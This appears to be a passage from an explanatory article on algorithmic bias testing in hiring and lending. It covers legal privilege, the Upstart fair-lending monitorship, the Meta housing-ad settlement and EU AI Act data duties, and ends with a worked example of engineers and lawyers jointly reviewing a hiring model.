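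In a statement quoted in ITPro's *The claims in the suit are false*, Workday said that it "rigorously" tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its testing in a fact sheet. The court disagreed because Workday had disclosed only that the tests existed, and had done so outside the litigation. If Workday argued at trial that the tests had found no harm to protected groups, it would probably have to disclose them, because a company can rarely rely on test results while keeping them secret.

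Most engineering tests will not qualify for the privilege. A team that measures selection rates to decide whether to launch is testing for a business purpose, and Houston Harbaugh warns that companies will struggle to claim privilege afterwards for routine compliance testing. Lenders have a separate privilege for "self-tests" under the credit and housing laws, provided they correct likely violations. This privilege covers tests that create new information, such as sending testers who pose as borrowers. It does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is how a lender would normally check a model.

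An engineer's candid message can therefore reach a court. If an engineer writes, "The model still marks down career breaks, but we launch on Monday," a claimant could use the message to show that the employer knew of the problem and kept the model. Deleting the message could be worse than having written it. Engineers can limit the risk by recording what they measured and what they did next, and by leaving words such as "illegal" to lawyers. For example, an engineer could write, "Women pass at 23% and men at 30%; we are testing two other versions," which is as candid as the first message and more accurate.

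### The choice not to test

A company that never tests for bias has no test results that could be used against it, and it won't find a less discriminatory model that it could later be accused of refusing to use. Few rejected applicants sue, and federal agencies no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in hiring, so some employers may decide that it is cheaper not to test.

Not calculating selection rates protects an employer less than it seems to, because an expert for the claimants can calculate them from the employer's records. The employer would then learn of a gap between groups from its opponents and have to prove business necessity with whatever evidence it had. Bussing advises employers to monitor outcomes by group and involve a lawyer if necessary, since fixing a problem costs less than a case like *Mobley*.

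Under California's regulations, a court or agency hearing a discrimination claim may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, including its "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope", the results and the employer's response. An employer that found a gap and did nothing may therefore be worse off than one that found none. The regulations do not require employers to test, but a lack of testing can count against them, and a good result does not guarantee a defence.

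The California rule also makes privilege less useful. An employer that keeps all its tests secret cannot ask a court to count them in its favor. Houston Harbaugh recommends separating tests for legal advice from tests for compliance, which would leave the employer some tests to show the court. But both kinds of test would use the same applicants and the same model, so a disparity that the lawyers find in private will probably appear in the compliance tests too.

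The hypothetical employer would do better to test early. Its engineers could have calculated the impact ratio of 0.77 in minutes and compared other versions before launch, when no applicant had yet relied on the results. After a year of use, the employer would have the same ratio and also a list of the women the model had rejected.

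## How engineers and lawyers can review a model together

The hypothetical employer's engineers could calculate an impact ratio by themselves, but they could not decide alone what to do about it. Switching to another model might reduce accuracy. An engineer can measure the loss, a lawyer can judge whether the law requires the employer to accept it, and a manager knows how it would affect the business. At least seven decisions need this kind of cooperation.

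| Decision | What the engineer supplies | What the lawyer supplies | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | What a model can realistically predict | Which aims the law accepts | The manager responsible for hiring or lending |
| Target | How people recorded the outcome, and with what errors | Whether the outcome relates to the job or loan | The same manager, once the lawyer can defend the choice |
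| Comparison group | Who is in the data, and in what numbers | Whom a court would compare | The lawyer |
| Tolerated loss of accuracy | The size of the loss and its uncertainty | How closely an alternative must match | A senior manager outside the modelling team |
| Cut-off | Errors and selection rates at each possible cut-off | Whether the cut-off reflects a real need | The manager responsible for hiring or lending |
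| Use of group data | The stage at which a method needs the data | Whether the law allows that use | The lawyer |
| New review | Signs of drift, and changes to the model | Complaints, and changes in the law | Either the engineer or the lawyer can demand one |

A manager should set the tolerated loss before she sees the two models, because afterward she can pick a figure that excludes the one she dislikes.

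### What lenders' staff told interviewers

American lenders have tested credit models for discrimination for decades. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how this testing works. They approached more than 100 people, partly through their own contacts, and wrote separate questions for each profession after a pilot with six participants. One researcher coded each transcript and a second checked the coding. Such interviews can show how a review goes wrong, but not how often. People who agree to discuss fair lending may also care about it more than their colleagues.

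Most earlier studies concerned technology companies and product teams. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) drew on interviews with 35 practitioners from 25 teams at ten companies. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023) covered 23 practitioners in seven roles, through 17 interviews and a series of workshops. Many recruits dropped out, possibly because the topic is sensitive. Compliance staff are even harder to recruit, which makes the lending interviews unusual.

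Everyone Black and colleagues interviewed at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team, but the team only advises. One engineer explained that an executive may decide a less discriminatory model is not worth its cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the old one.

At many lenders, the team sees a model only after the modellers have finished it. The modellers have no access to data on race, and at some firms they may not see the results of the disparate-impact test either. The same engineer described modellers being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. This was tolerable when models were small and easy to rebuild, but it wastes a lot of time with large ones. Another engineer quit partly because of it.

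Some modellers set too strict a threshold by treating the existing model's score as a pass mark. If it scored 0.50 on a measure of how well it separates defaulters from other borrowers, they would reject an alternative that scored 0.49. Yet a lender may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and one vendor asked why lenders could not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. Thresholds can also be too lenient. One lender rated a model as low risk if its predicted default rates for each racial group matched past rates. If the lender had once charged black borrowers more, the higher payments may have caused some of their past defaults, and the check would not reveal this.

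Legal caution also limited what lenders tested. They mostly looked at race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law covers other characteristics. A lawyer said testing without a legal mandate could create legal risk. Many lenders also avoided methods that use group data in training, even where researchers consider them more effective.

Separating modellers from testers makes it harder for a modeller to build race into a model, and it gives the lender evidence that nobody did. Testers who did not build the model also have less reason to excuse its faults. One lender lets modellers use an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, because after 150 attempts they could work out demographic information indirectly. The limit also reduces the risk of D-hacking, in which a version passes by luck.

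These are good reasons to restrict access to individual records and to keep a final test set from the modellers, but weak reasons to hide the overall results from the people who have to fix the model. Some lenders have moved towards this arrangement. Their modellers first build the best-performing model, and named members of the same team then test it for disparate impact.

Lenders did this work mainly because regulators examined them. A lawyer at one lender said the company worried more about an unpleasant examination than about lawsuits. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed the effects test from its credit rules, so lenders are probably under less pressure to keep these teams now.

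### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's platform uses machine learning to assess consumer loans for banks and investors. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that Upstart's use of data on borrowers' education could disadvantage people of colour. The three organisations appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, working with data scientists from Sentrana and statisticians from BLDS. Lawyers and engineers reviewed the model together from the start, but the reviewers and Upstart never agreed on how much loss of accuracy to tolerate.

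The third of the monitor's four reports, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), explains the test. Both sides used a confidential error score that combined the risks of default and early repayment, where lower was better. Black applicants' approval rate was less than 0.90 times that of white applicants, which triggered a search for alternatives under the monitor's method. The search found "Model 2", which narrowed the gap in approval rates but had an error score 4.8 points higher than the existing model's.

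Upstart tests two models on the same portions of its data and checks whether one is reliably better. The monitor instead estimated how much the existing model's average score might vary by chance. This standard error was 10 points, so the monitor proposed accepting any alternative that scored no more than 10 points worse. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of models.

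| Portion of data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model's error | 470 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 530 | 500 |
| Alternative's error | 474 | 495 | 505 | 516 | 535 | 505 |
| Difference | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The existing model's average has a standard error of 10, so the monitor would accept an alternative that averages 505. But the alternative is worse on every portion, and the standard error of the average difference is only 0.3, so Upstart would reject it.

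Upstart's method is better for telling whether one model is less accurate than another, because testing both on the same data gives a more precise comparison. The monitor's range also depends on the amount of testing. With 15 portions instead of five, the range would have been about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have passed. A lender should not be held to a smaller loss in accuracy merely because it tested more thoroughly.

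Upstart's method does not establish whether a reliable difference matters to the business, which is what the legal dispute is about. Relman Colfax, the monitor, had some evidence that the difference did not matter much. In one experiment, an alternative model's error was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor treated this result with caution, partly because it had used later data to choose which inputs to remove. Model 2 also predicted default about as well as the existing model.

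Other evidence favoured Upstart. The monitor estimated that Model 2 would increase accepted loans by 3.7%, which would raise Upstart's fees, but would cut the expected profit of its banks and investors by 3.6%. The estimate assumes that the existing model's predictions are correct, so it is biased against any alternative. Still, Upstart argued that it depends on money from its partners, who are very sensitive to accuracy. It also normally updated a model only for a gain of at least 1 point, which suggests that 4.8 points mattered to it.

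Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor recommended its method rather than Model 2 itself. In the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor records that Upstart refused this recommendation but adopted nearly all the others, including the 0.90 trigger. The monitor conceded that a court might require an alternative to be equally accurate, but warned that lenders applying such a rule would rarely adopt a less discriminatory model and that their testing could become "window-dressing".

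The two sides were measuring different things, so more data would not have ended their disagreement. They could have combined their methods by measuring the difference directly, as Upstart did, and comparing it with a loss they had agreed in advance to accept. They asked regulators for guidance on such questions, but the CFPB has since moved in the opposite direction.

### The Meta settlement

The parties in a case against Meta agreed on numbers in advance. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms* summarises the June 2022 complaint, which alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to determine which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. Meta settled within a week, paying $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreeing to build a system to reduce the disparities.

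The parties made the complaint measurable by comparing two audiences for each advertisement. The eligible audience is the users who fit the advertiser's criteria, and the actual audience is the users who see the advertisement. The Justice Department calls the difference between them the variance. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 57% of the actual one, the variance for sex is 7%. In January 2023 the parties agreed on how many housing advertisements had to stay within a variance of 10%, and how many within 5%. Meta had to meet these targets in stages.

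The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth report from the case, covers May to August 2024. Meta met all eight targets in that period.

| Variance | Target, ads with 300 or more views | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
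| Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated Meta's figures and got the same answers, but it worked from totals that Meta had supplied for each advertisement. It had no data on individual users, so it tested Meta's method on artificial data. In those tests, the results changed with the minimum probability that Meta required to assign a user to a racial group. Guidehouse considered Meta's choice of 50% reasonable and found that the data's other weaknesses did not affect compliance.

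The targets are clear enough for an engineer to build to and an outsider to check, but they are narrow. About 16% of the advertisements with 300 or more views still had a variance above 10% for estimated race. There were no targets for religion, disability, national origin or family status, which the complaint also covered. Variance is measured against the eligible audience, so an advertisement whose targeting criteria excluded most black users could still have a variance of zero. The settlement separately addressed part of that problem by barring Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options related to protected characteristics.

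The parties negotiated the 10% and 5% limits for one company's system, so another company cannot assume that the Fair Housing Act allows a 10% variance.

### Data duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data will also have to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text of these requirements. High-risk systems include those for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness. An employer that builds its own hiring model and uses it under its own name counts as a provider.

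Providers must also address their assumptions about what the data measure. In the hiring example, this should lead the engineers to acknowledge that "qualified" records a manager's opinion of an application.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring and credit systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. A private employer's system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

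The same regulation changed the rules on sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. A new Article 4a lets providers process this data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, such as artificial or anonymised records, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Since July 2026 this permission has also covered organisations that use a high-risk system that someone else made. Engineers and lawyers can therefore prepare together before the duties begin.

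Article 10 still does not give engineers a legal standard to test against. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), it is unclear which biases lead to discrimination and what evidence would show that a provider has done enough about them. *It's complicated* (2025) notes that the duty to mitigate bias applies to input data, though it requires more than technical measures. An employer could therefore balance its training data and still put women at a disadvantage by choosing a cut-off that few of them reach.

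*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a person overseeing a hiring system should apply EU discrimination law rather than the provider's statistical measures of fairness. Neither a fairness metric nor compliance with Article 10 of the Act therefore settles whom to compare, whether the employer can justify a disadvantage, or whether a less harmful method exists. The engineers' work could still matter in a dispute, because public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation kept under the Act if they need it for their work.

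### A joint review of the hiring model

Suppose the hypothetical employer, which is in the United States, reviews its model before anyone new applies. The head of hiring, an engineer and a lawyer first meet to settle the seven decisions. Then a tester who did not build the model runs the comparison.

The head of hiring wants the model to save recruiters' time. The lawyer replies that saving time explains why the company wants software, but not why the software should reject these particular people. They agree on the more specific aim of finding applicants who are likely to do the job satisfactorily, given that recruiters have time for 530 interviews per 2,000 applicants.

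The engineer then explains that the model learned from managers' opinions of application forms. The lawyer doubts she could defend that target. They commission a job analysis and train a small panel to grade applications against it, with names removed. The panel's grades are still opinions, so supervisors who have not seen the scores will also rate new employees after six months.

Before anyone sees a new result, the head of hiring agrees to tolerate a loss of 1 percentage point in accuracy. With the number of interviews fixed, that adds 20 mistakes per 2,000 applicants, with ten more interviews wasted and ten more good applicants passed over. She expects more interview no-shows than that anyway.

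Model B, the alternative that passed more women, came from a search through old test files, so its advantage may be partly luck. The tester runs both models on 8,000 unused archived applications, half of them from women. The models disagree on 400 applicants. The panel grades only those 400, because the rest cannot affect the difference in accuracy. It does not know which model passed whom. Model B is right on 210 of them, and Model A, the current model, is right on the other 190.

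difference = (210 − 190) ÷ 8,000 = 0.25 percentage points

standard error ≈ √400 ÷ 8,000 = 0.25 percentage points

The 95% range for Model B runs from about 0.24 points less accurate than Model A to 0.74 points more accurate, so any loss is well within the limit. Model A passes 30% of the men and 23% of the women in the archive, and Model B passes 28.8% and 24.2%. The impact ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.84, a smaller improvement than was estimated from the old files. The remaining gap in pass rates is about 4.7 standard errors, so the employer needs to justify Model B as well.

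They also disagree about the cut-off. The lawyer objects that nobody has shown that people below it cannot do the job. The head of hiring cannot offer 2,000 interviews, but she finds time for 30 more per round. The company will give these to applicants chosen at random from those below the cut-off. If it hires some of them, the engineers will learn how such people perform.

The lawyer gives her opinion on the risk of a lawsuit separately, since a court may one day read the record of the review:

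| Decision | Choice | Reason | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find people likely to do this job satisfactorily | Recruiters cannot interview everyone | Head of hiring |
| Target | Panel grades now, job ratings after six months | Managers' labels had no tested link to the job | Head of hiring, on the lawyer's advice |
| Comparison group | Everyone who applies for this job, by sex, race and age | The screen affects all of them; small groups need several rounds of data | Lawyer |
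| Tolerated loss | 1 point, fixed before the test | Ten wasted interviews and ten missed applicants per 2,000 are affordable | Head of hiring |
| Cut-off | 530 by score, plus 30 by lot from the rest | It reflects interview capacity, not a minimum standard | Head of hiring; lawyer's objection noted |
| Group data | Only the tester sees individual records, to compare finished models | The model must not use sex to score anyone | Lawyer |
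| Model | B, for one hiring round | Accuracy within the agreed limit and a smaller disparity; no evidence yet on job performance | Head of hiring |
| New review | After any change to the model, cut-off, job or advertising; a 1-point fall in accuracy; a wider gap; a complaint or change in the law; or when the job ratings arrive | Each could change one of the reasons above | Engineer or lawyer |
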